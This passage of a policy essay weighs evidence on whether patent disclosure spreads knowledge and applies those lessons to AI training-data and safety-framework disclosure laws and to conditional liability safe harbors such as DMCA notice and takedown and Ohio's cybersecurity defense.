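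The result's implications are less clear for documents that anyone can already find online. In their VoxEU column on an earlier version of the study, the economists reported that the effect was strongest after libraries introduced searchable databases and vanished once the Internet made patents available everywhere. Patents may have remained just as useful even though living near a library no longer gave anyone an advantage.

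The US patent office used to keep each application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999 generally required publication after 18 months for applications filed from November 29, 2000. According to CEPR, 26 Nobel laureates had opposed early publication because they thought it would stifle the flow of new inventions.

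*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) compared 316,563 US patents with their European "twins", applications for the same inventions at the European Patent Office. That office had always published applications after 18 months. If a US patent began to attract more attention and its twin did not, the new US law was probably the reason.

Relative to their twins, the American patents received 14.7% more citations from later patents over ten years. The wait for the first few citations fell by 25% to 29%. Very similar patents became slightly less alike, while more distant patents in the same field became more alike. Hegde and colleagues interpret this as a sign of less duplicated research and more borrowing between related areas.

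The shorter wait is weaker evidence than it looks because the study measures it from filing, so earlier publication would shorten it even if readers behaved as before. The citation counts avoid this problem because they start at publication, but they show a gain only over longer periods, with a 5.7% increase over five years and a decrease over three.

The design also assumes that American inventors mostly hadn't read the European twin, even though it was already public and usually in English. The study's explanation is that people tend to search their own country's patents. Two further tests support this. The effect was larger for inventions whose foreign twin was in Japanese, and very small for applications that an international office had already published in a central collection. If this explanation is right, a document can be public for years without reaching many of the people who could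 use it.

Neither study tests whether readers would learn more from a better description. *The Effect of Patent Disclosure Quality on Innovation* (Dyer, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by comparing patent examiners. Applicants can't choose their examiner, and some examiners are much more lenient about disclosure than others. The lenient ones grant patents with significantly worse descriptions, and those patents lead to significantly less follow-on innovation.

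One concern with this approach is that an examiner who is strict about descriptions may also insist on narrower exclusive rights, which would give competitors more room to innovate for reasons unrelated to what they read. Still, this study probably has the most direct lesson for AI bills, because it suggests that the benefit depends on someone enforcing the standard, and the RISE Act has no equivalent of a patent examiner.

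In *Linguistic Metrics for Patent Disclosure*, Kong, Dulleck and colleagues looked for signs of deliberate vagueness in 40,949 US patent applications on nanotechnology, batteries and electricity. They used measures from research on second-language learning. They expected universities to write more clearly than companies, since universities have more reason to publicize their work, and found that universities did.

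The gap fits the skeptics' suspicion that companies hide what they can, but it could also arise without any intent to conceal, because a university's attorney can often work from a finished academic paper while a company's attorney may have only internal notes. A readable patent may also be incomplete, for example if it explains a process clearly but omits the one temperature at which the process works.

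Researchers can also test the effect of withholding disclosure by studying secrecy orders, which the US government uses to forbid inventors to reveal inventions that might threaten national security. The economist Daniel Gross studied orders from the Second World War in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023). According to Furman and colleagues' summary of an earlier version, later patents were less likely to cite inventions that had stayed secret for longer. Words from secret chemical patents were also less likely to appear in catalogs of chemical products, which suggests that secrecy delayed commercial use as well as research.

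De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2023), in *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?*, studied secrecy orders from 1982 to 2002. They looked at citations to the older, public patents that the secret ones cited, because a drop in citations to the secret patents themselves would prove little when nobody could see them. According to Furman and colleagues, the older patents received fewer citations while the orders were in force, perhaps because fewer people were led to that line of research.

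Besides keeping the patent unpublished, though, a secrecy order stops the inventor from discussing the work at a conference or selling a product that reveals it. These studies are therefore good evidence that hiding an invention slows down other inventors, but weaker evidence that those inventors would have learned about it from the patent. The government also chooses inventions with military uses for these orders, and knowledge of other inventions may spread differently.

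### What citations and patent counts miss

Most of these studies measure learning by counting citations or new patents. But an inventor may never have read the work their patent cites. Patents cite earlier work to help establish what is new about the invention, and an attorney can find that work while preparing the application, or an examiner can add it afterwards.

Written Description, a blog on patent scholarship, raised this problem with an early draft of the twin study. Faster publication may have informed patent attorneys when they filed, but not inventors while they were inventing. Applicants might then have abandoned fewer applications because their attorneys knew what to avoid claiming, even if laboratories duplicated as much work as before. The blog still described this as a real benefit, since published applications help prevent people from patenting what already exists.

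Hegde and colleagues checked whether companies also began to cite their own earlier patents more often. They found no consistent increase, so a general trend toward citing more patents probably doesn't explain the result. But this check doesn't resolve the objection about attorneys, who would also find more of other companies' patents after the law changed.

People can also learn from a patent without leaving a trace in the data. Suppose an engineer reads a competitor's battery patent, realizes that her own project would duplicate it, and stops. Her company may save two years of work, but it files no patent and cites nothing. In a count of local patents, her decision looks like a loss. A manufacturer that follows the instructions in an expired patent doesn't appear in the data either. The studies could therefore understate the value of disclosure.

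Local patent counts can also overstate how much knowledge disclosure transmits. A library might teach people what the patent office tends to accept, which could lead them to patent ideas they already had. Furman and colleagues found little sign of this. The extra patents were not of noticeably lower quality, as measured by citations, and librarians were not allowed to help anyone prepare an application. The evidence on vocabulary is more convincing than either count, because technical words from distant patents are hard to explain unless somebody had read about the technology, though that person could have been an attorney rather than the inventor.

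### What readers report

Ouellette (2011), in *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?*, surveyed 211 nanotechnology researchers. According to her summary in IPWatchdog, 64% had read patents, and 60% of those who read them for scientific rather than legal reasons found useful technical information. One researcher had found laboratory recipes not published elsewhere. Another said they trusted patents more than journal articles because academics deliberately leave out essential steps.

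But only 38% of the people who had read patents thought they could reproduce the inventions from them, even though the enablement rule roughly requires patents to make that possible. Ouellette and some former colleagues also read nanotechnology patents themselves. They found useful information that was missing from scientific journals, but many of the patents lacked details needed to reproduce the invention.

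Only 3 of the 211 respondents seemed to avoid patents because of the risk of higher damages. Most respondents were academics, whom patent owners have less reason to sue, so this result is reassuring about universities but is weak evidence about companies. One IPWatchdog reader also doubted the figure, arguing that anyone who understands this risk knows not to admit to it.

Industry surveys are also fairly positive. *A Survey of Empirical Evidence on Patents and Innovation* (Sampat, 2018) reviews several. In a 1994 survey, American research managers rated patents as a moderately or very important source of information for about half of their recent projects. Japanese managers ranked patents above every other source. European inventors ranked them second, behind customers and users.

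These results are hard to reconcile with the view that almost nobody learns from patents. The 38% figure can be consistent with the gains in the natural experiments, because a patent can be useful without being complete. Pfizer's chemists mainly needed to know which molecule to work on, and could work out much of the rest from their training. Other readers may want to know which approach has already failed, or what a competitor is working on. The surveys and experiments show roughly what one would expect if many patents contain good clues and fewer contain full instructions.

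Differences between fields explain some of the remaining disagreement. A chemist who finds a molecular formula in a patent and an electrical engineer who finds a vague diagram can both describe their experience accurately and reach opposite conclusions about whether patents transmit knowledge.

Surveys can't measure how much innovation would be lost without patents, because a researcher who found a recipe in a patent can't know whether she would have found it elsewhere a month later. The natural experiments come closer to measuring that loss, but they don't show who read the documents. Roin's claim seems too strong, at least for chemistry, but there is much better evidence for the complaint that many patents fall short of the legal standard.

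### Whether the offer of a patent draws out secrets

None of this evidence shows that anyone revealed a secret because of the patent system. In the library study, the same patents would have existed without the new libraries. The 1999 law changed the publication date for inventors who had already decided to apply. Examiners also see only inventions someone has chosen to patent.

Economists have long argued that inventors would have disclosed their patented inventions anyway. The argument is strong for a drug, because a competent laboratory can work out its structure once it is on sale, although the patent may still bring the information out several years earlier. The argument is much weaker for a cheaper way of making the drug, which a company might keep secret for decades. A patent on the process would give the public more information it would otherwise lack, but the company also has more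 reason not to apply for one.

Many companies refuse to disclose an invention in exchange for a patent. In the 1994 survey, nearly half of the main reasons for not patenting an invention were that the company feared competitors would invent around the patent or that it didn't want to disclose the invention. In Japan, 46% of companies named disclosure as their most important reason, nearly twice the American share. These answers partly contradict the skeptics, because a company wouldn't worry about publishing a document that taught its competitors nothing. They also show that offering patents often fails to bring out the information companies most want to protect.

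Sampat summarizes some of the most relevant historical evidence, which comes from the economist Petra Moser's study of exhibits at two nineteenth-century world's fairs. Many of the inventions on display were unpatented. Countries without patent laws contributed a substantial share of the inventions, mainly in industries where secrecy worked well. Inventors in those industries could evidently do without patents, so the offer of one may have had little influence on them.

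Moser also found that chemists patented more and relied less on secrecy after the periodic table was published in 1869, because the table helped competitors work out what a product contained. Invention in chemistry then became less geographically concentrated, which suggests that patents helped spread the knowledge. But chemists began to patent more when their secrets were already becoming harder to keep, so the patents may have disclosed little that competitors couldn't soon have discovered. Easier reverse engineering could also have spread the knowledge by itself.

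Under the 1999 law, an American applicant could avoid early publication by giving up foreign patents, and only 8.6% of successful applicants did so in the first three years. Most apparently preferred foreign protection to a longer period of secrecy. But this figure leaves out inventors who chose secrecy and never applied, and they are the people a better offer would have to persuade.

Legislators who offer AI developers a liability shield in return for documents will have the same difficulty, since even full participation wouldn't show that the shield had made anyone more open. They would learn more by comparing what each developer published before and after the offer, particularly if some similar developers were not eligible.

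### Whether the exclusive right is worth its cost

Patents raise prices and restrict people who want to build on the invention. Whether they are worth these drawbacks depends largely on how much research the exclusive right encourages, which most of the disclosure studies don't try to measure. Ouellette thinks disclosure is more valuable than most scholars believe, but she doesn't think it justifies the drawbacks. In her view, the reason to have patents is to encourage people to create inventions and bring them to market.

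The evidence that patents encourage invention varies by industry. In a 1986 survey of 100 American manufacturers by the economist Edwin Mansfield, companies said that without patents they would not have developed 60% of their drug inventions and 38% of their chemical inventions. In most other industries, companies said they would have developed the vast majority anyway. The economist Josh Lerner studied changes in patent law in 60 countries between 1850 and 1999 and found that stronger protection did not lead a country's inventors to invent more, judging by the patents they filed in Britain.

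The exclusive right can also obstruct the people disclosure is meant to help. Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman tested this by studying patents that a US appeals court had reviewed. When the court invalidates a patent, the description remains public, but the owner can no longer stop anyone from using the invention. The right therefore changes while access stays the same, the reverse of the library study. The comparison is fairly reliable because the court assigns judges at random, and some are more inclined to invalidate patents than others.

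After an invalidation, later patents cited the invention about 50% more often. The increase came from computers and communications, electronics, and medical instruments and biotechnology, with no significant effect for drugs, chemicals or mechanical inventions. The sample included only patents that someone thought worth fighting over in an appeals court, so the typical patent may obstruct later inventions much less.

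These studies suggest that the patent bargain works best in chemistry and drugs. Patents there contain the most useful information and encourage the most research, and they don't seem to hold back later inventors much. The bargain seems to work less well in electronics and computing. Electrical engineers save little time by reading patents, software startups rank them as the least effective way to protect a competitive advantage, and the exclusive rights seem to hinder later work. An average across all industries would hide this difference.

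Hegde and colleagues found that companies' research spending rose by about 4% for each additional 16 months or so by which the 1999 law accelerated publication in their field. The Nobel laureates had feared that companies would cut research because competitors could copy it sooner. This result is less secure than the one on citations because it has no European twins as a control, and companies in fields with slow patent examination may differ in other ways. It also concerns only the effect of publishing earlier, so it can't show whether the information justified granting the exclusive right.

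Governments can sometimes improve disclosure without granting additional rights. Patent libraries, for example, gave local inventors better access to descriptions that patent holders had already disclosed in exchange for their patents. In a survey from the early 1990s, the average library reported spending only about $57,000 a year on its patent services, including salaries.

The company Celera kept part of the human genome in a private database, and the economist Heidi Williams found that this led to large declines in follow-on research. She and Sampat later found no strong effect of gene patents on follow-on research in either direction. They suggest that gene patents may have done less harm because they made the DNA sequences public, whereas researchers needed Celera's agreement to use its data. The patent office also requires applicants to list the exact sequences they claim, which leaves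 much less room for vague drafting than a general duty to describe the invention.

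## What AI developers' disclosures reveal

Disclosure rules for AI developers mostly require prose, unlike the patent office's rule on DNA sequences. Developers have now published enough prose to show what readers can learn from it.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest measure covers foundation models, the large general models on which many other products depend. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. A company earns a point for publishing, for example, the size of its training data or the results of risk tests it ran before release.

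The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies scored lowest on the properties of their training data (15% of the available points), how people use their models (25%) and computing power (26%).

The fall in the average exaggerates how much companies changed. Only 9 indicators carried over unchanged, and the researchers made many of the others stricter. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and all three scored poorly. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

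Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four published the results of risk tests when they released the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help sell a model, whereas risk results could help someone sue. This supports the argument that developers need legal protection before they will be candid. But the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, had no such protection. They sell mainly to businesses, which probably ask harder questions than users of consumer chatbots. IBM also had less to lose than a leading lab, since it estimates that the model cost only about $10 million to build.

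### Filings in California and Europe

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires "a high-level summary" of the datasets behind a generative AI system (*Civil Code section 3111*). An earlier draft would have required "a description". Legislators softened the wording after industry groups objected, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

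OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. It lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data (data that AI models generate), but it doesn't name any datasets. The law also requires developers to explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) says its datasets further the company's mission to build models that "unite emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)".

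Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's filing more detailed than those from OpenAI and Google, but not specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* is harsher, calling the filing apparently "written to be maximally vague". These judgments are compatible because a developer can address every item on the list and still tell readers only what they already knew about the industry.

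The EU's training summary uses a template with tick boxes, size ranges and specific questions. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, graded the five summaries they could find in January 2026 against up to 242 criteria. Apertus, a Swiss public research model, received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 received a D and an F. In answer to a question about whether it had used public data to train the model, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". (Microsoft had not labeled the document as its official summary, so it may not have intended it as one.)

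The grades reflect how well each developer filled in the form, but the graders couldn't check whether the answers were true because they had no access to the developers' records.

At that point the researchers found nothing from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) argues that if small teams can complete the template, well-funded labs can too. This is a good answer to complaints about paperwork, but a weaker one to complaints about revealing secrets, because the Swiss team released its data and training code along with the weights, so describing them gave away nothing more.

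Larger developers began filing summaries in 2026, as the August 2 start of enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes models from Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Mistral for which the lab could find no summary.

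### One vague answer and one informative answer

OpenAI filed its summary for GPT-6 Astra the day before it released the model in the EU. The template calls for the most relevant domain names crawled, but OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives categories instead, such as "document-hosting and sharing services" and "region-specific portals". In the same part of the form, OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, and states that it is designed to obey robots.txt, a file in which website owners tell crawlers what they may copy.

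A publisher who knows the crawler's name, GPTBot, can search her server's records to see which pages it requested and when, and can block it in future. The list of categories doesn't show whether her site was crawled. Neither disclosure would reveal that OpenAI had obtained her books from somebody else's website. Shen and colleagues point out that to learn this, she would need to be able to ask whether a particular work is in the training data and get a yes or no. They found no law that requires developers to offer such a search.

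An engineer at a rival company gains almost nothing from either answer, since she could have guessed the categories and GPTBot's name doesn't help her build a model. OpenAI also reports using more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text, but this is the template's highest range and has no upper limit.

Neither answer would help a safety researcher who wanted to know whether the model was trained on dangerous biology or on the questions later used to test it. Another part of the form would be more useful to her, though not to the publisher. OpenAI states there that it generated synthetic data with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, so she could test whether faults in those models reappear in GPT-6 Astra.

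### Promises under SB 53

The safety frameworks that large developers publish under California's SB 53 contain promises as well as descriptions. Nobody seems to have graded them the way Blankvoort and colleagues graded the EU summaries. Anthropic's *Frontier Compliance Framework*, published in December 2025, explains how the company assesses risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over its models. Outsiders can't see all the evidence behind a framework, but they can compare it with what the company does later.

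The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made this kind of comparison in February 2026, when it accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. The group could not have made its accusation without the published framework, but the loose wording also gave OpenAI its defense.

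### Why a model is harder to describe than a molecule

Pfizer's chemists found Pliva's antibiotic patent and learned from the structure it disclosed exactly which molecule to make. They could make it by a different route, check the result with standard instruments and expect it to behave like Pliva's.

A description of an AI model doesn't identify one exact model. The architecture determines how many weights there are and how they connect, but training determines their values. A model with 8 billion weights fills about 16 gigabytes if each weight takes two bytes. To reproduce the values, an engineer would need the same data in the same order, the same settings and random starting values, and a record of every change the developers made during training. Even then, small differences in hardware or software could produce a different model.

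She would also need money. IBM's $10 million estimate consists of $4 million for processing data, $2 million for finding good settings, $2 million for the final run of the main training stage and $2 million for later training and experiments. Someone with IBM's settings could skip the search for them but would still have to pay for the training, while someone with only a general description would have to pay for both.

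Releasing the weights avoids this expense for people who only want to use or test the model, but it doesn't show them how to build another. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

Written descriptions can still spread methods. In 2017 Google researchers published a paper on the transformer, the architecture behind most of today's language models, and engineers elsewhere used it to build their own models without copying Google's. A competitor may need only an idea like that, but a safety researcher usually needs to know how a particular model behaves and can't find out by building a similar one. A detailed account of training methods may therefore help a developer's competitors more than the researchers a disclosure law is supposed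 to serve.

### Patents on machine learning

A patent on a machine-learning method, like any other patent, must describe the invention well enough for a skilled reader to make and use it. US courts have applied this requirement leniently to software. In *Fonar v. General Electric* (1997), the federal court that hears patent appeals reasoned that once a patent discloses what a program does, writing the code is normally routine. That assumption is fair for billing software but much less safe for a model whose accuracy depends on data the patent doesn't identify.

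An appeal board of the European Patent Office took a stricter view in 2020, in case T 161/18. The applicant wanted to patent a way of using a neural network to estimate how much blood the heart pumps from blood pressure measured elsewhere in the body. The applicant disclosed only that the training data should cover patients of different ages, sexes, builds and states of health. The board found this insufficient because a skilled reader would not know which data would make the network work.

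The law professor Tabrez Ebrahim argues in *Artificial Intelligence Inventions and Patent Disclosure* (2020) that AI's opacity and the difficulty of replicating its results undermine the purpose of patent disclosure, and that the law should require more disclosure. Many respondents to a 2019 US patent office consultation thought the existing rules were adequate. The European case partly supports this view, since the board rejected the application without a new rule. But an examiner who can't train the network still has to judge from the application alone whether the listed data would be enough.

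### Depositing the thing itself

Patent law has another solution for inventions that words can't convey. In the 1960s chemists at the drug company Upjohn sought a patent on antibiotics made by a soil microbe. Nobody could have built the microbe from a description, and a reader might have searched the soil for years without finding it. The chemists therefore deposited a living culture with a government collection, and a US court accepted this in *In re Argoudelis* (1970). Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, one deposit at a recognized institution can support patent applications in all member countries.

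*Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2011), by Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern, measured the value of access to biological samples. It studied the American Type Culture Collection, a biological resource center that authenticates and stores cells and microbes and supplies them to researchers. Scientists may choose to deposit their most promising materials, which would make the center look more useful than it is. To avoid this problem, Furman and Stern used collections that moved to the center for reasons unrelated to their scientific promise, such as a change in funding or a scientist's new job.

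The articles describing these materials had been published before the materials moved. Furman and Stern measured how often other scientists cited each article before and after the move, and compared the change with that for similar articles whose materials had not moved. The move increased citations by more than half in their lower estimates and more than doubled them in their higher ones.

Since the text of the articles stayed the same, the gain probably came from easier access to the materials and greater confidence that they were genuine. That confidence was valuable because many laboratories had unknowingly worked with cell lines contaminated by HeLa, a fast-growing line of cancer cells. The move may also have publicized the articles, and citations measure learning as imperfectly here as they do for patents.

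The World Intellectual Property Organization asked in 2020 whether a similar deposit system would be useful for algorithms. Depositing a model's weights would let researchers study the exact model without rebuilding it. For the most capable models, though, the custodian would have to keep the weights on its own computers, because nobody could recall a copy once it was released.

Readers learn very little from the deposits required for US copyright registration. The owner of a computer program normally submits the first and last 25 pages of its source code. If the code contains trade secrets, the owner can submit only the first and last 10 pages, or black out part of the 50 pages as long as more is visible than hidden. At 50 lines to a page, a program with a million lines fills 20,000 pages, so a 20-page deposit contains a thousandth of it. The pages help identify the work, but nobody could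 rebuild or test the program from them. Registration lets the owner of an American program sue for infringement and, if the owner registers early enough, claim statutory damages.

### What makes a disclosure informative

Specific questions help get specific disclosures. OpenAI named no datasets for California, but on the EU form it named Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), its crawler and three models that produced synthetic data. The difference in penalties may also have contributed. Shen and colleagues cite EU fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, against a maximum of $2,500 per violation in California. Still, a company can't easily leave out its crawler's name when the form has a field for it. The question about domain names failed because OpenAI could answer it with prose. A field that accepted only web addresses would have prevented that.

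Legislators also need to decide who will use the disclosures. Supporters of AB 2013 hoped to inform consumers, protect workers, reduce bias and ease copyright problems, but the resulting summary is too general for almost any of these purposes. A novelist needs a way to search for her book, while a hospital needs error rates for patients like its own. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes a European Parliament proposal for an itemized list of every copyrighted work used in training, which would let the novelist find her book but wouldn't give the hospital error rates.

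Even a well-designed form produces answers that need explaining. OpenAI told California that it began collecting data in about 2018, but told the EU that its crawled data dates from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. Perhaps the earlier date refers to pages someone else had collected. A patent examiner who noticed this kind of gap could ask the applicant about it. The European Commission can act on complaints, but a publisher who reads the EU summary has no right to an answer from OpenAI.

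Finally, someone has to check whether developers' disclosures are true. The European Commission does not plan to audit the content of the training data summaries, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Food labels show the risk of leaving disclosures unchecked. Shen and colleagues recount that when the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet regulators later abandoned random sampling. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach, with independent checks on companies' safety claims.

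A similar check could work for training data. Suppose a developer let authors search the data for their books, and an auditor with access to the data tested the search on 1,000 books it knew were there. If the search missed 200 of them, perhaps because it overlooked translations or altered text, authors would know that a book could be in the data even if the search didn't find it.

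## Safe harbors for firms that follow set procedures

A legislature that offers a conditional liability shield usually wants to change what firms do as well as what they publish. The United States has offered such shields to companies that issue financial forecasts, online services whose users infringe copyright, and firms that hold personal data. Researchers have studied how firms responded to each.

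### Notice and takedown

Section 512 of the US Copyright Act, passed in 1998, protects online services from paying damages when their users infringe copyright. Suppose someone posts a photographer's picture on a blogging site without permission. She can send the site a notice that identifies the picture and where it appears. If the site removes it promptly, she generally can't collect damages from the site, though she can still sue the poster. The poster can send a counter-notice, and the site then restores the picture after 10 to 14 business days unless she goes to court.

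The site doesn't have to search for infringement, but it can lose its protection if it knows about a particular infringement and leaves it up. Every service that wants protection, including one that only provides internet access, must also adopt and reasonably implement a policy of terminating the accounts of "repeat infringers" in appropriate circumstances. The Act doesn't define "repeat infringer" or set the number of violations that requires termination.

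Online services widely adopted notice and takedown, which an entrepreneur quoted by Karaganis and Urban described as "written into the DNA" of the internet sector. Copyright owners also use it heavily. Google's search engine received a few dozen notices in all of 2008 and about two million requests a day by 2016, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*.

Two million takedown requests a day are too many for people to read, so large copyright owners use software to send them and large services use it to process them. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) examined a random sample from more than 100 million requests sent over six months. They judged over 28% of the requests questionable. Nearly 5% did not target the allegedly infringing material, and another 24% raised other concerns, such as a possible fair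 use defense.

Section 512 makes a site's protection from damages depend on prompt removal, and sites do remove material promptly. They have little reason to check for mistaken notices. A site that refuses a valid notice may lose its protection, but if it obeys a mistaken one and removes a critic's lawful review of a film, most of the harm falls on the critic.

Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the 28% figure doesn't describe takedown requests in general, because the sample consisted mostly of notices to Google. A questionable notice may also turn out to be valid, and a count of bad notices doesn't measure how much piracy the good ones prevented. Urban and colleagues also found that the faults vary by sender. The problem with automated notices was mostly in how they identified the work, while notices from smaller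 copyright owners more often rested on a weak legal claim.

The US Copyright Office reviewed section 512 in 2020 and concluded that the balance had tilted against copyright owners. It criticized courts for being too lenient with services, both on what a service must know before it has to act and on how it must deal with repeat infringers. For example, a federal appeals court had accepted the unwritten policy of a small video site whose owner decided for himself which users to remove. The Office recommended that Congress require services to have a clear, written and public policy on repeat infringers.

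### Cox and the repeat-infringer condition

The internet provider Cox shows how a company can satisfy the wording of a condition while defeating its purpose. Cox's policy was to send warnings, suspend service and consider termination after a thirteenth notice. But around 2010 a manager emailed staff that they could reconnect customers soon after terminating them, and that the violation count would then restart. He explained that staff still had to carry out the termination for Cox to qualify for the safe harbor, but after that "we have fulfilled our obligation".

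A federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that Cox had not reasonably implemented its policy and so had no safe harbor. The emails became public only because a music company sued. An outsider who read the policy would have had no reason to suspect that Cox was ignoring it.

Sony and other music companies also sued Cox. They relied on more than 163,000 infringement notices and argued that Cox kept repeat infringers online for their subscription fees while cutting off customers who didn't pay (Harness IP, *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs*, 2026). A jury awarded them $1 billion. In 2024 a federal appeals court threw out the award and ordered a new trial on damages, but upheld the jury's finding that Cox was liable for contributing to its customers' infringement.

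The Supreme Court reversed that finding on March 25, 2026. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to use its service for that purpose. Copyright owners can prove that intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. The judgment was unanimous, but AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) notes that Justice Sotomayor wrote separately to argue for keeping other grounds of liability.

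The ruling probably leaves internet providers with much less reason to terminate repeat infringers, because they would now win most lawsuits over that infringement even without the safe harbor. Suppose disconnecting these customers would cost a provider $5 million a year in lost subscriptions. With a 5% chance of a $1 billion verdict, the expected loss from keeping them is $50 million, so disconnecting them is worthwhile. With a 0.1% chance, the expected loss is only $1 million, and the provider would do better to keep them.

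Sites that host users' material have more reason to keep complying. They store and display the copies, decide what stays up, and may earn advertising money from a particular video, so copyright owners can still try to hold them liable on other grounds. It is too early to tell whether either group has become less cooperative. But Congress wrote the conditions in 1998 on the assumption that courts would hold services liable fairly often, and a court decision has made the safe harbor less valuable without changing those conditions.

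### Hospitals that encrypted their data

Most US states require companies to tell customers when their personal data are lost or stolen. Many excuse a company if the data were encrypted, or scrambled so that only someone with a key or password could read them. By the end of 2008, 26 states had a blanket exception that applied even if the thief also had the key, while another ten withdrew the exception in that case. Security software companies had lobbied for broad exceptions, but critics pointed out that even trivial encryption could satisfy some of the laws.

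Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, studied 4,325 American hospitals from 2005 to 2008. Blanket exceptions for encryption in state notification laws encouraged hospitals to buy encryption software. In states with a blanket exception, the share of hospitals using it rose from 38% before the law to 52% afterwards. In states whose laws had no blanket exception, it rose only from 50% to 54%. Blanket exceptions had no such effect in states that exempted hospitals from their notification laws altogether, which suggests that the legal reward was responsible.

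Hospitals that used encryption were more likely to suffer a publicized data loss. About 1.9% of hospitals had one in an average year. After accounting for each hospital's size, finances and other software, Miller and Tucker found that encryption was associated with an increase of 0.4 percentage points in the likelihood of a loss.

Hospitals with more data might be more likely both to encrypt it and to lose some of it, which would make encryption look harmful even if it wasn't. Miller and Tucker therefore used the state exceptions to isolate hospitals that had encrypted because of the law rather than their own risks. They then estimated that encryption increased the risk of data loss by 1.5 percentage points. Since half of the hospitals used encryption, that implies a risk of roughly 2.7% with it and 1.2% without it.

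The increase came from lost equipment and fraud by insiders. Theft showed no clear change. Miller and Tucker suggest that employees may take less care of a laptop when they believe its contents are secure, and that managers may pay less attention to which employees can open patients' files. They also suggest that hospitals that encrypt to gain a legal benefit may do it less thoroughly than those that want to protect their data. They call the carelessness explanation speculative and had no data on how employees behaved.

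In 2006, a thief stole a laptop containing the records of 28,400 Troy Beaumont Hospital patients from a nurse's car in Michigan. The files were encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer. Under a blanket exception for encrypted data, a hospital in that position would not have to notify its patients.

The study is weaker evidence that encryption harmed patients, because a lost laptop of properly encrypted files counts as a data loss if the press reports it, even if nobody can read the files. Miller and Tucker think encryption very probably limits the harm from stolen data. The breach records came from volunteers who followed the news and requested government files, so they omit losses that nobody publicized. The hospital survey also asked only whether a hospital used encryption, so a hospital that encrypted one database gave the same answer as one that encrypted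 everything.

The larger estimate also assumes that the exceptions affected data losses only by encouraging encryption. If states that adopted the exceptions also began publicizing breaches more for another reason, the estimate would be too high. Miller and Tucker got a similar result after removing breaches that volunteers had found in official state databases, but they could not rule out every such difference between states. A doubling of the risk also seems like a large effect for a false sense of security to have.

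An exception also does some harm if the duty it removes was useful. Miller and Tucker found no clear effect of the notification laws themselves on publicized breaches, but *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, a study of firms in general, found that breaches fell significantly after states adopted these laws, especially among firms that relied more on sensitive customer data. If the second finding is right, a blanket exception removes some useful pressure from hospitals that have encrypted their files badly.

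### Ohio's defense for firms with a security program

Ohio took a broader approach in 2018. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a company has an affirmative defense if it creates, maintains and complies with a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as one from the standards agency NIST. The defense covers tort claims alleging that poor security led to a data breach, but not contract claims.

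A company's security program must suit its size, its resources, and the sensitivity of its data, so a small clinic doesn't need the same controls as a hospital chain. After the final revision of a framework is published, the company has a year to conform to it. The condition for the safe harbor can therefore change with the threats without a new vote in the legislature. This condition also covers more ways to lose data than encryption does, because the program must include administrative and physical safeguards as well as technical ones.

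A company doesn't have to file its program with the state or publish it, so nobody can easily count how many have adopted one to gain the defense. There seems to be no published study of whether Ohio companies became more secure. Utah, Connecticut and Iowa have passed similar laws, but this shows only that legislators like the idea.

Conformity may also be hard to prove. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* notes that many of the listed frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process. A company might spend heavily on its program and learn only during a lawsuit that a court considers it inadequate.

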